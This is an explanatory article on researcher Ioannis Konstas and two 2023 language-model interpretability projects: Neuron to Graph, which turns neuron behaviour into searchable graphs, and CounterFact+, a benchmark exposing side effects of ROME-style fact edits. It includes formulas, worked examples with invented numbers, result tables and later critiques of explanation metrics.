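# Ioannis Konstas on interpreting neurons and testing edits in language models

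## Who Ioannis Konstas is and how the two papers began

Ioannis (Yannis) Konstas researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. In 2023 he worked with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, on two projects about the inner workings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One is Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method that turns the behaviour of a single unit inside a model into a searchable graph. The other is CounterFact+, a test for unwanted side effects of changing a fact that a model has learned. Both grew out of hackathon entries by other people. Konstas is a middle author on the resulting papers and shares their claims with his co-authors.

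### Career and stated aims

Konstas earned a first degree in computer science at AUEB, a university in Athens, in 2007 and a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh in 2008, according to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Welcome to Dr Ioannis Konstas*. He then wrote his doctoral thesis at Edinburgh under Mirella Lapata on concept-to-text generation, which means producing readable prose from structured data, such as a weather forecast from a table of temperatures and wind speeds. In his Heriot-Watt University profile, he says he completed the PhD in 2013, while the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics says he received it in 2014. Both may be right, since universities often confer a degree some months after the candidate finishes.

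He stayed on at Edinburgh as a postdoctoral researcher with Lapata and Frank Keller, then worked with Luke Zettlemoyer and Yejin Choi at the University of Washington from 2015 to 2017. Heriot-Watt then hired him as an assistant professor. He is now an associate professor there and co-leads the theme on safe and secure AI for robotics at the National Robotarium, a research facility in Edinburgh.

In his Heriot-Watt University profile, Konstas describes his main goal as building "Responsible, Safe, and Explainable AI Applications" with natural language processing. He has long been interested in language generation, and has worked on generating stories, maths word problems and text from program code. His current work is mostly on detecting online gender-based violence and using language models to write counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge abuse. He writes that he has "more recently"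 been looking into interpreting the reasoning and knowledge of language models "mechanistically".

He does not say what he means by "safe". Most of his own projects concern harms people already face, such as abuse, bias and chatbots that sound trustworthy but give wrong answers. In 2024 he co-edited the proceedings of a workshop on safety in conversational AI. He appears to have made no public statement in his own name about catastrophic risk from advanced AI or how governments should regulate it. His profile lists one invited talk, a June 2023 roundtable titled "Artificially intelligent?".

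### Tokens, weights and neurons

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary (the token's logit) and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here w is one candidate for the next token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "The Louvre is in", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability. To write a longer text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

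The numbers that determine these scores are the model's weights. Training runs the model over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) worked with three models in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced CounterFact+. The smallest has 355 million weights and the largest, GPT-J, has six billion. A fact such as the location of the Louvre ends up somewhere among a model's weights through training, without a programmer writing it into any particular one, and finding out where is hard.

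All the models in the two lines of work are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks that update them. Each block has two main parts. One, the attention layer, moves information between positions in the text. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, give the example of an induction head, an attention component that looks for repeated sequences. If "abc" occurred earlier and the text reaches "ab" again, the head raises the probability of "c". Nothing later in a text can affect the computation at an earlier token in these models, which mattered at the hackathon.

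The other part of the block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer, which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the incoming vector by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

a = f(w · x + b)

The vector x represents the current token in its context, w and b are the neuron's weights, and a is its activation, one number per token. Researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is high. In the model that Foote and colleagues studied, f also depends on the other neurons in the layer and makes it less likely that many of them fire at once. That model is tiny by present standards, but it still has 18,432 neurons, 3,072 in each of its six blocks.

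Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what such parts do. In *N2G*, the earlier of their two papers, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the field as studying single neurons and the circuits they form. They say its ultimate aim is to break a model down into parts that people can understand and use that knowledge to make the model safe. Researchers usually studied a neuron by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly and looking for what those passages had in common. This is slow, and it can mislead because a reader may settle on a neat pattern when the neuron's real behaviour is messier.

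Model editing works on the same parts of a model, but its aim is to change one fact rather than to explain what a part does. The editor changes some weights without retraining the whole model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that does this by altering a single MLP layer. It can make a model place the Louvre in Rome.

### The hackathon of November 2022

Apart Research held its interpretability hackathon in November 2022, online and at sites in Paris, London, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. The event page, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, lists the hosts as Apart Research, its staff member Esben Kran, and Neel Nanda, an independent interpretability researcher who had built much of the software that newcomers to the field were using. Nanda opened with an introductory talk. About 70 people submitted 25 entries. Participants rated one another's projects, and Nanda and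 Kran made the final choice of winners. Two of the four winning projects led to the papers Konstas co-authored.

For his entry, Alex Foote wrote a program to help with the chore of reading a neuron's top examples. It took a passage that strongly activated a neuron and removed words one at a time until it had the shortest text that still produced a similar activation. It then used BERT, an older language model that is good at filling in blanks, to swap each remaining word for likely substitutes, and measured the activation again. This produced a set of short texts that activated the neuron and a set of nearly identical ones that did not. In one example, a neuron fires on a snippet of markup for a journal figure. Its activation stayed at 2.90 through several changes near the end of the snippet, but fell to 0.05 or less when the opening punctuation was missing or the figure's code was replaced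 with another word.

Nanda called the entry "a really awesome project" and said he would like to discuss making it a sturdier tool. He also found a flaw. Cutting or replacing words after the token where the neuron peaks is, in his words, "totally meaningless", because information in this kind of model flows only forwards. The changes in the example probably came too late in the text to matter, which would explain the suspiciously constant 2.90. Foote and colleagues corrected this in the published method by discarding what follows the peak token, and they give Nanda's reason for doing so. By then Nanda had joined the project as second author.

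Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates entered a project on the hazards of ROME. They edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome and looked for damage elsewhere. They described the edited fact as "loud". Given the words "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome". The ROME paper had included a test of specificity, the degree to which an edit leaves everything else alone, but its test questions did not mention the Louvre and so missed the problem. The team proposed a harder version, Specificity+, and predicted that it would expose the fault, but had not yet run it as a full benchmark. They also reported that ROME's edits did not carry over to the facts that logically follow from them.

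Nanda called this entry "a clever minimal example of finding a hole in the ROME paper's metrics". He thought the result fitted a general worry about model editing, that it should be much easier to make a model give one answer in one setting, while breaking its behaviour elsewhere, than to cleanly change what it knows. He was careful not to single out ROME's authors, saying that their metrics were better than those in other papers and that editing is hard to do well.

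Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues state in their acknowledgements that they ran the first versions of their experiments at the hackathon. Foote and colleagues do not mention the hackathon in theirs, but their paper almost certainly grew out of a project there. The paper and the project have the same first author and the same two central steps, pruning a passage and then varying it with a BERT-type model.

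### The collaboration

Foote's team published two papers in the spring of 2023. Foote, Nanda, Kran, Konstas and Fazl Barez wrote the April paper, which appeared at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh joined them for the May paper. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Julia Persson, Kran, Konstas and Barez published the CounterFact+ paper, also in May.

Barez is the most likely link between Apart Research and the Edinburgh academics, though no source explicitly states that he brought them together. His Foresight Institute speaker biography lists him as co-director at Apart, a PhD researcher at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and a visiting scholar at Oxford, and he gives all three affiliations on the CounterFact+ paper. He has since moved to Oxford, where he leads a laboratory on technical safety and governance, and the Oxford Martin School's page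 *Dr Fazl Barez* lists Apart as a past position.

Konstas also belongs to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, a joint venture of Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh. Its *CDT RAS Annual Review 2022* lists him among the centre's academic supervisors and Barez among the students who started in 2019. The review does not match students to supervisors, so it is not evidence that Konstas supervised Barez.

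It is hard to tell from the bylines what Konstas contributed. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Barez are marked as equal contributors on the CounterFact+ paper, as are Foote and Barez on the April N2G paper. The May paper marks the same two for "significant contribution". Konstas has no such mark and is listed fourth on all three papers, and the April paper misspells his first name. In this field the people who did most of the experiments usually come first and a senior researcher often comes last. A place in the middle could mean regular advice on the design, help with the writing, or a good deal more. His affiliation does not clarify his role either. The CounterFact+ paper and the April paper list him under the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, and the May paper lists him under his own school at Heriot-Watt, though he plainly held the same job.

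Konstas, Barez and Cohen wrote one more paper together that spring, this time led by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone of the University of Edinburgh, with Barez as equal first author and some funding from Apart. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models adjust when a Python program swaps the names of two built-in functions. After the line "len, print = print, len", a programmer who wants the length of something has to call print. The team took 1,000 real functions from GitHub, put a swap in front of each, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, and to the corrected code. Every model gave the wrong version the higher probability every time. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's text-based GPT-3, the larger models favoured it more strongly. Chat models, which had to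 choose between the two versions, did slightly better. Anthropic's chose correctly in 10 to 18 per cent of cases and OpenAI's in under 4 per cent.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that language models lack a deep understanding of code and that scale alone will not supply it. The first conclusion is a fair reading of how the models behaved on this task. The second is a forecast based on a few model sizes per family, all from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about later coding systems. In 2024, Konstas, Houman Mehrafarin and Arash Eshghi studied a related question, whether two models that answer multi-step questions correctly are reasoning or picking up cues. Both models exploited words that recur across the parts of a question. Flan-T5 held up better than LLaMA 2 when the researchers controlled for facts the models had already learned and for the names in the text.

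## Neuron to Graph: turning a neuron's behaviour into a graph

N2G automates the job of reading a neuron's top passages and looking for a common theme. A theme that a reader finds by eye may not hold in other text. Foote and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons that seemed to represent one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. A theme found by eye is also hard to check, because it makes no exact predictions. N2G produces a graph that predicts, as a number, how strongly the neuron should activate on each token of a new text.

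### From passages to a graph

N2G starts from Neuroscope, Nanda's online database, which lists the 20 training passages that activate each neuron most strongly. Each passage is 1,024 tokens long. N2G finds the token in each passage where the neuron's activation peaks and discards everything after it. It then takes the peak token alone and adds the preceding tokens one at a time, nearest first, until the activation on the peak token is at least half its value in the full passage.

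Next, N2G scores how much each remaining token matters. It masks the token, which means replacing it with a meaningless padding token, and runs the model again:

I = 1 − a_masked / a

a is the activation on the peak token in the snippet, and a_masked is the activation after masking. A score near 1 means that the neuron barely responds without the masked token, and a score of 0 means that masking it makes no difference. This formula is from the April paper by Foote and colleagues. The May paper inverts the ratio, which would give the most important tokens large negative scores. That must be an error, since the rest of the paper treats tokens with high scores as important.

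A snippet contains only one wording of whatever the neuron responds to. To find others, N2G masks each important token in turn and uses DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT, to fill the gap with likely substitutes. It runs the model on each new snippet and keeps those that activate the neuron at least half as strongly as the original did.

N2G stores the results in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. The sequences run backwards, so the tokens on which the neuron fires are just below the root, and each branch leads from one of them back through the earlier context. In the April version, a context token appears by name only if its importance is above 0.75. Otherwise the program puts in an "ignore" node, which matches any token. The end of the branch holds the neuron's activation as a fraction of its highest activation in the training data.

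To make a prediction, the program looks for the current token just below the root, then steps backwards through the text and down the trie at the same time. If it reaches the end of a branch, it returns the stored activation. If several branches match, the May version returns the highest value, and if none match, it returns 0. The program also draws the trie as a graph for human readers, with firing tokens in red and context in blue. The drawing merges repeated tokens and omits the ignore nodes.

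### An example with invented numbers

Foote and colleagues illustrate the method with a real neuron that fires on "except" when a word such as "everyone" comes before it. The sentences and numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose one of the neuron's top passages contains "By nine o'clock everyone except Tom had left". The activation on "except" is 4.0, and the neuron's highest activation anywhere is 5.0. The program drops "Tom had left" and tries "except" alone, which gives 0.6. That is less than half of 4.0, so the program adds "everyone", which raises the activation to 3.2, and then stops.

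Masking "everyone" lowers the activation to 0.4, so its importance is 1 − 0.4/3.2 = 0.875, which is above the threshold. (The formula as printed in May would give −7.) DistilBERT predicts "everybody", "nobody" and "people" as substitutes, with activations of 3.0, 2.8 and 0.9. A substitute needs an activation of at least 1.6, so "people" is discarded. The trie now has "except" below the root, with three branches leading to "everyone", "everybody" and "nobody", which hold the values 0.64, 0.60 and 0.56.

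Given "They invited everybody except Sam", the program finds "except", steps back to "everybody" and predicts 0.60. Given "I would come, except it is raining", it finds "except", but the comma before that word matches no branch, so the program predicts 0. It would also predict 0 for "everyone here except Sam", unless another snippet had added an ignore node between the two words.

Each ignore node stands for exactly one token, so the trie is more rigid than the drawing suggests. For example, one neuron in layer 4 responds to "category: reptiles" when the fragment "idae", as in the gecko family Gekkonidae, has appeared earlier at varying distances. The drawing shows this dependency clearly, but the trie can match it only at distances that occurred in the examples.

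### How well the graphs predict

For the May 2023 test, Foote and colleagues used their small six-layer model, which uses the SoLU activation function. They split each neuron's 20 passages at random, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one Tesla T4 graphics card.

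Precision is the share of predicted firings that happen, and recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicts. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are. The team compared N2G with two lookup tables built from the same ten passages. Token lookup records the highest activation seen for each token and ignores context. N-gram lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

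| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | N-gram lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The figures are averages over the neurons in a layer. N2G has the best F1 throughout. Its advantage over token lookup comes from precision, which means the context it keeps is useful, though token lookup has higher recall in every layer. N-gram lookup is rarely wrong when it predicts a firing, but it misses most firings.

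The graphs approximate neurons fairly well in the first two layers but poorly in the last, where about six in ten predicted firings do not happen. The April test, on 50 random neurons per layer, showed a similar fall, from 0.74 to 0.42. The authors say this is because early neurons tend to respond to a few tokens in narrow contexts, while later ones respond to more abstract concepts that can be worded in many ways. A typical layer 0 neuron needs one of a few preceding words, or none, to fire. A layer 3 neuron in the April paper responds to text about software licensing, and its graph is tangled. The authors expect the problem to be worse in larger models.

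### What the graphs revealed

Because the graphs are data, a program can search them. Foote and colleagues looked for neurons that had the same token among their firing tokens and their context tokens. One they found fires on many unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeated sequence of the form "ab...ab". They say it appears to be an in-context learning neuron, which helps the model use patterns from earlier in the same text. The search was useful, but a person had to recognise the rule, because a trie can only list particular tokens and cannot express "any token that has occurred before".

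They also compared every neuron with every other and found 60 pairs whose graphs overlapped by more than 90 per cent in both firing tokens and context tokens. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 had identical graphs. The researchers suggest that the model may spread one feature over several neurons, or that it learned backups because training randomly switched neurons off. If a harmful behaviour depended on such a group, an engineer would need to find and disable every neuron in it. Still, these are only 60 of about 170 million pairs, and identical graphs show only that two neurons respond alike on a few strongly activating passages.

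Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Their graphs often have separate parts. One graph has three, which correspond to a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English phrase "a fun, over the top". This separation could make such neurons easier to interpret, though according to the paper this needs more testing.

### What the test leaves out

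All the test passages came from the 20 on which the neuron is most active. The April paper acknowledges that this excludes weaker activations. The scores therefore reveal little about how a graph would perform on ordinary text, where it might predict many firings that don't happen, or the neuron might respond weakly to something else.

The choice of model helped too. The researchers picked a SoLU model because its neurons are more likely to have a single meaning. They say N2G also works on models with more common activation functions but may capture less of what their neurons do.

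An N2G graph describes only what triggers a neuron, and does not measure the neuron's effect on the model's output. This is the method's most important limit for safety. A neuron that fires on "except" might raise the probability of a name, lower the probability of a full stop, or have almost no effect on the next word. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know which of these the neuron does.

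### Explanations in English

In May 2023, between the two N2G papers, OpenAI published a different way to automate the same task. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short English explanation of each neuron from examples of its activations. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Like N2G, this method does not cover a neuron's effect on the output.

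Foote and colleagues responded in their May paper that English explanations are harder to use in further automated work. A program can find every graph that contains "import" by matching text, whereas searching English explanations, or using them to compare neurons, requires judging whether two phrases mean the same thing. This is a fair point, and the 60 pairs are an example of what the graphs' structure makes possible.

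An English description works better than a graph when a concept can be worded in many ways. For example, "text about software licences" covers new sentences, while a graph covers only the tokens in its examples and DistilBERT's substitutes. The April paper acknowledges that N2G seems to work better for neurons that respond to syntax, such as the brackets in an "if" statement, than for those that respond to meaning. To address this, it suggests matching similar tokens instead of identical ones.

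But an explanation that reads well may still be inaccurate. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They tested whether each neuron fired on phrases that fitted its explanation and only on those. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. They also swapped a neuron's activation for its value on a different input, and found no evidence that the model's answer changed as the explanation implied.

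One reason for the gap is that OpenAI's score used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the explanation can get a perfect score as long as "2001" does not appear in the sample. Huang and colleagues' F1 of 0.56 is not comparable with N2G's figures, which come from another model and a different kind of test text, but it does show that the English explanations were not clearly more accurate than N2G's graphs.

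### Who used N2G afterwards

Apart Research built N2G into DeepDecipher, a website and programming interface for looking up neurons. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) describes a search by token and a similarity score, both based on N2G graphs. At publication the site covered 25 models but had N2G data for only one, the SoLU model from the original test. A search for "apple" found eight neurons. Five responded to the company, two responded to the fruit, and one was ambiguous. A search for "hello" found seven neurons, and a search for "hola" found none. The second search may have missed neurons that respond to "hola", since a neuron could do so without the word appearing in its top passages.

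By 2024 much of the field had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active units, called latents, out of a very large set. The hope is that each latent will have one meaning even where neurons have several. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this form at OpenAI:

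z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector x comes from the language model, and TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to bring the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The team's largest autoencoder, applied to GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

Gao and colleagues turned to N2G because of a weakness in OpenAI's own method. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" scored well. Catching such errors requires measuring precision, which was extremely expensive with GPT-4 and far cheaper with an improved N2G. For each latent in their GPT-2 autoencoders, they drew up to 16 activating passages at random to build the graph and another 16 to measure recall. Random passages are an improvement on the original N2G's top 20 because they include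 weaker activations.

They found that TopK autoencoders had more predictable latents than an older design, with over 1.5 times the recall and slightly lower precision. They also replaced the latents with N2G's predictions and checked how well GPT-2 still predicted text. The graphs explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent words did. But they wrote that N2G is "only able to capture very simple patterns", and called for more expressive methods that also need little compute.

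In 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues were still using N2G. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, they trained autoencoders on whole steps of a model's reasoning rather than on single tokens, and used N2G to find the patterns behind each dimension. On school maths problems, F1 rose from 53 to 79 per cent as they relaxed the limit on how active the dimensions could be. They concluded that the looser setting gave each dimension a clearer meaning. But part of the gain may have come simply from dimensions being active more often. Gao and colleagues had warned that latents which fire very often are trivially easy to predict, and in this autoencoder 29 per cent of dimensions were active on average.

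### Doubts about explanation scores

N2G and OpenAI's method both assume that a good explanation lets one predict a neuron's activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) casts doubt on many common metrics for measuring this, finding that they barely change when the experimenter makes massive changes to the concept labels.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on normal language models and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, latents from the random copies often scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from the trained models, even though the random copies had learned nothing. But latents from the random copies mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied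 to single tokens in later layers.

Chen (October 2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that crude rules could beat the language models that judge explanations. In one popular test, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. For 500 features of GPT-2, answering yes whenever the middle token was marked achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the test's code, but a rule that only counted marks did nearly as well. OpenAI's 2023 benchmark has a similar flaw. It lists the five most activating passages first, and predicting activity on those five gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

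The explanations do have some value, however. When Chen cut passages at random points to remove the clue, a small open model reached 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one. The result undermines any score published without a crude rule's score for comparison. N2G is fairly safe from this criticism because its graphs beat token lookup, one such rule, in every layer.

### Whether neurons are the right unit

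A method for explaining neurons is of limited use if neurons are the wrong thing to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from neurons to features, such as directions in a model's activations, because individual neurons are so often polysemantic. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found autoencoder latents much more interpretable than neurons, but it compared them using automated scores, so the doubts about those scores also apply to this result.

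Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the shift in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that could carry out a task with all the others held at their average activation. Earlier comparisons had measured an MLP layer's output, which mixes its neurons together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the sets about 100 times smaller, and a better way of choosing neurons closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about 200 neurons were enough to choose between singular and plural verbs almost as well as the whole model.

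They also tested how neurons affect the output. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 cases. *ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers, automates this analysis by separately describing what triggers a neuron and which next words it promotes or suppresses.

These results make neuron-level tools worth building again, but they do not show that each neuron has one meaning, because a small set of neurons can control a task even if those neurons do other things in other contexts. The sets are also still too large to interpret easily. The Dallas question involved 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out 23 by hand.

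*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that neurons and transcoder features overlap. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP layer, with many sparse features in place of neurons. Many of those features were copies of single neurons. The rest varied between training runs, but they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented. Applying N2G only to neurons would miss those concepts.

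## CounterFact+: a harder test for the side effects of edits

An N2G graph describes when a neuron fires. ROME works on the next step, in which an MLP layer turns its neurons' activations into an output. It can change that output for one subject, such as the Louvre, and CounterFact+ tests what else the edit changes.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP layer contains two matrices of weights. The first, together with a fixed function, produces the neurons' activations. The second, W, multiplies the list of activations k and gives a vector v, which the layer adds to the model's running representation of the token:

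v = Wk

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory that stores each value v under a key k. At the last token of "The Louvre", the key identifies the museum and the value carries facts about it, including its location. To make the model place the Louvre in Rome, the edit has to change W so that it returns a new value v* for the Louvre's key k*, while changing its other outputs as little as possible.

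ROME finds the key by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the activations. It then searches for a value. It adjusts v* until putting it in place of the layer's output makes "Rome" a very likely continuation of "The Louvre is in". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Louvre is a", so that the Louvre remains a museum. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

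Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is a matrix that summarises the keys the layer normally receives, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

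The fraction on the right measures how much k resembles the Louvre's key. It is 1 for the Louvre itself and, if the method works, near 0 for the Eiffel Tower. But the key represents only the subject. The activations at "Louvre" cannot depend on later words, so the layer outputs the new value whether the rest of the text is about the museum's city, its architect or Barack Obama.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), and a setting called λ controls how strongly it protects existing facts. FT-L is a simpler baseline that trains one layer on the new fact and caps how far any single weight can move. The cap comes from *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* by Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), who found that without it a model learned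 the new facts but got almost all the others wrong.

### What CounterFact measured

Before CounterFact, a common test of specificity was to ask an edited model about a randomly chosen fact. Meng and colleagues found this uninformative because, on GPT-2 XL, all seven editing methods they tried scored between 23 and 25 per cent, while the unedited model scored 24. They argued that an edit was most likely to damage facts about similar subjects, and built CounterFact to test those facts.

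Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to edit into the model and ten neighborhood prompts. For the Louvre, these would ask about other places that really are in Paris. The Neighborhood Score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model still prefers the original answer:

NS = (number of prompts where P\*(o_c) > P\*(o\*)) / (number of prompts)

P\* is the probability in the edited model, o_c is the original answer (Paris) and o\* is the edited object (Rome). A prompt counts as a success if Paris is more likely than Rome, even if the model's top answer is neither.

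ROME did well on this test and seemed to avoid the trade-off between specificity and generalization. On GPT-J, its Neighborhood Score was 78.9 per cent, compared with 83.0 for the unedited model, and the edited model preferred the new answer on 99.1 per cent of rephrased questions about the edited fact. Fine-tuning without a cap reached 96.6 per cent on the rephrased questions, but its Neighborhood Score was only 10.3. FT-L had a Neighborhood Score of 78.6 per cent but managed only 47.9 on the rephrased questions.

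### Loud facts and two changes to the test

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that this result depended on the prompts not mentioning the edited subject. As in the hackathon project, mentioning the Louvre after the edit led GPT-2 medium to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and it raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The researchers call both effects "loud facts".

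CounterFact misses both effects, so Meng and colleagues' criticism of the older test, that it checked the wrong things, also applies to theirs. Its neighborhood prompts do not mention the edited subject, so the layer rarely receives the key that ROME changed. And the Neighborhood Score compares only two answers, so "Vatican" could become far more likely without affecting it.

CounterFact+ addresses the first fault by putting the edited statement in front of every neighborhood prompt. The paper calls the benchmark dynamic because the prompts change with the edit. For the second fault, the team added a metric, Neighborhood KL divergence, that covers the whole vocabulary:

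NKL = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P\*(w))

P(w) is the unedited model's probability for token w as the next token, and P\*(w) is the edited model's probability on the same prompt. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The benchmark averages this result over all the prompts.

CounterFactPlus has a similar name but is a different test. Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it in *STEAM* to check whether a model can reason with an edited fact.

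### One prompt worked through

The edit in the first CounterFact record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The ten neighborhood prompts, including "The native language of Montesquieu is", are about other native speakers of French. (The paper's main text gives the prompts' shared answer as English, but the record in its appendix shows French.) In CounterFact+, the Montesquieu prompt comes after the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English."

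The probabilities below are invented to show how the two metrics work. They treat the rest of the vocabulary as a single token.

| Prompt | Model | French | English | Welsh | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unedited | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Original | Edited | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| With the edit in front | Unedited | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| With the edit in front | Edited | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

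On the original prompt, the edited model passes the Neighborhood Score test because French is still more likely than English. But the edit has made Welsh more than ten times as likely, and the KL divergence reflects this:

0.70 log(0.70/0.45) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.10) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.25) + 0.18 log(0.18/0.20) ≈ 0.24

When the edit is put before the prompt, English becomes more likely than French in the edited model, which therefore fails. The KL divergence rises to about 0.44. The unedited model also shifts towards English with the added sentence, but it still passes. KL divergence compares the two models on the same prompt, so it does not count the shift that the sentence causes in the unedited model.

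### What the harder test found

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested one edit at a time, with these results for GPT-J. The margin is the average probability of the original answer minus that of the edited object, so a negative margin means the wrong answer is more probable on average.

| Method | Score, CounterFact | Score, CounterFact+ | Margin, CounterFact | Margin, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
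| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

MEMIT has the best Neighborhood Score of the three editing methods on CounterFact, but FT-L has the best on CounterFact+. The same switch occurs on GPT-2 XL, where ROME falls from 0.76 to 0.14, MEMIT from 0.77 to 0.32 and FT-L from 0.71 to 0.38.

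The results for KL divergence on GPT-J are similar. Adding the edited statement multiplies it by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L. MEMIT's relative increase is the largest because its divergence starts very low, and ROME's divergence is still almost twice MEMIT's on CounterFact+. On GPT-2 XL, however, MEMIT still does slightly better than FT-L on this metric, so the ranking does not change on every model.

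The ratios between methods are more trustworthy than the published KL values, which look far too small. For ROME on GPT-J, the paper reports a KL divergence of 0.000018 on CounterFact+, but the table shows that the edit moved the average margin by 0.23, from 0.11 to −0.12. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift that large requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.23²/2, or about 0.026, more than a thousand times the published figure. The evaluation program may have averaged over the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens instead of summing. If so, ROME's real figure would be about 0.9, and the ratios would be unchanged.

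### Objections to the test

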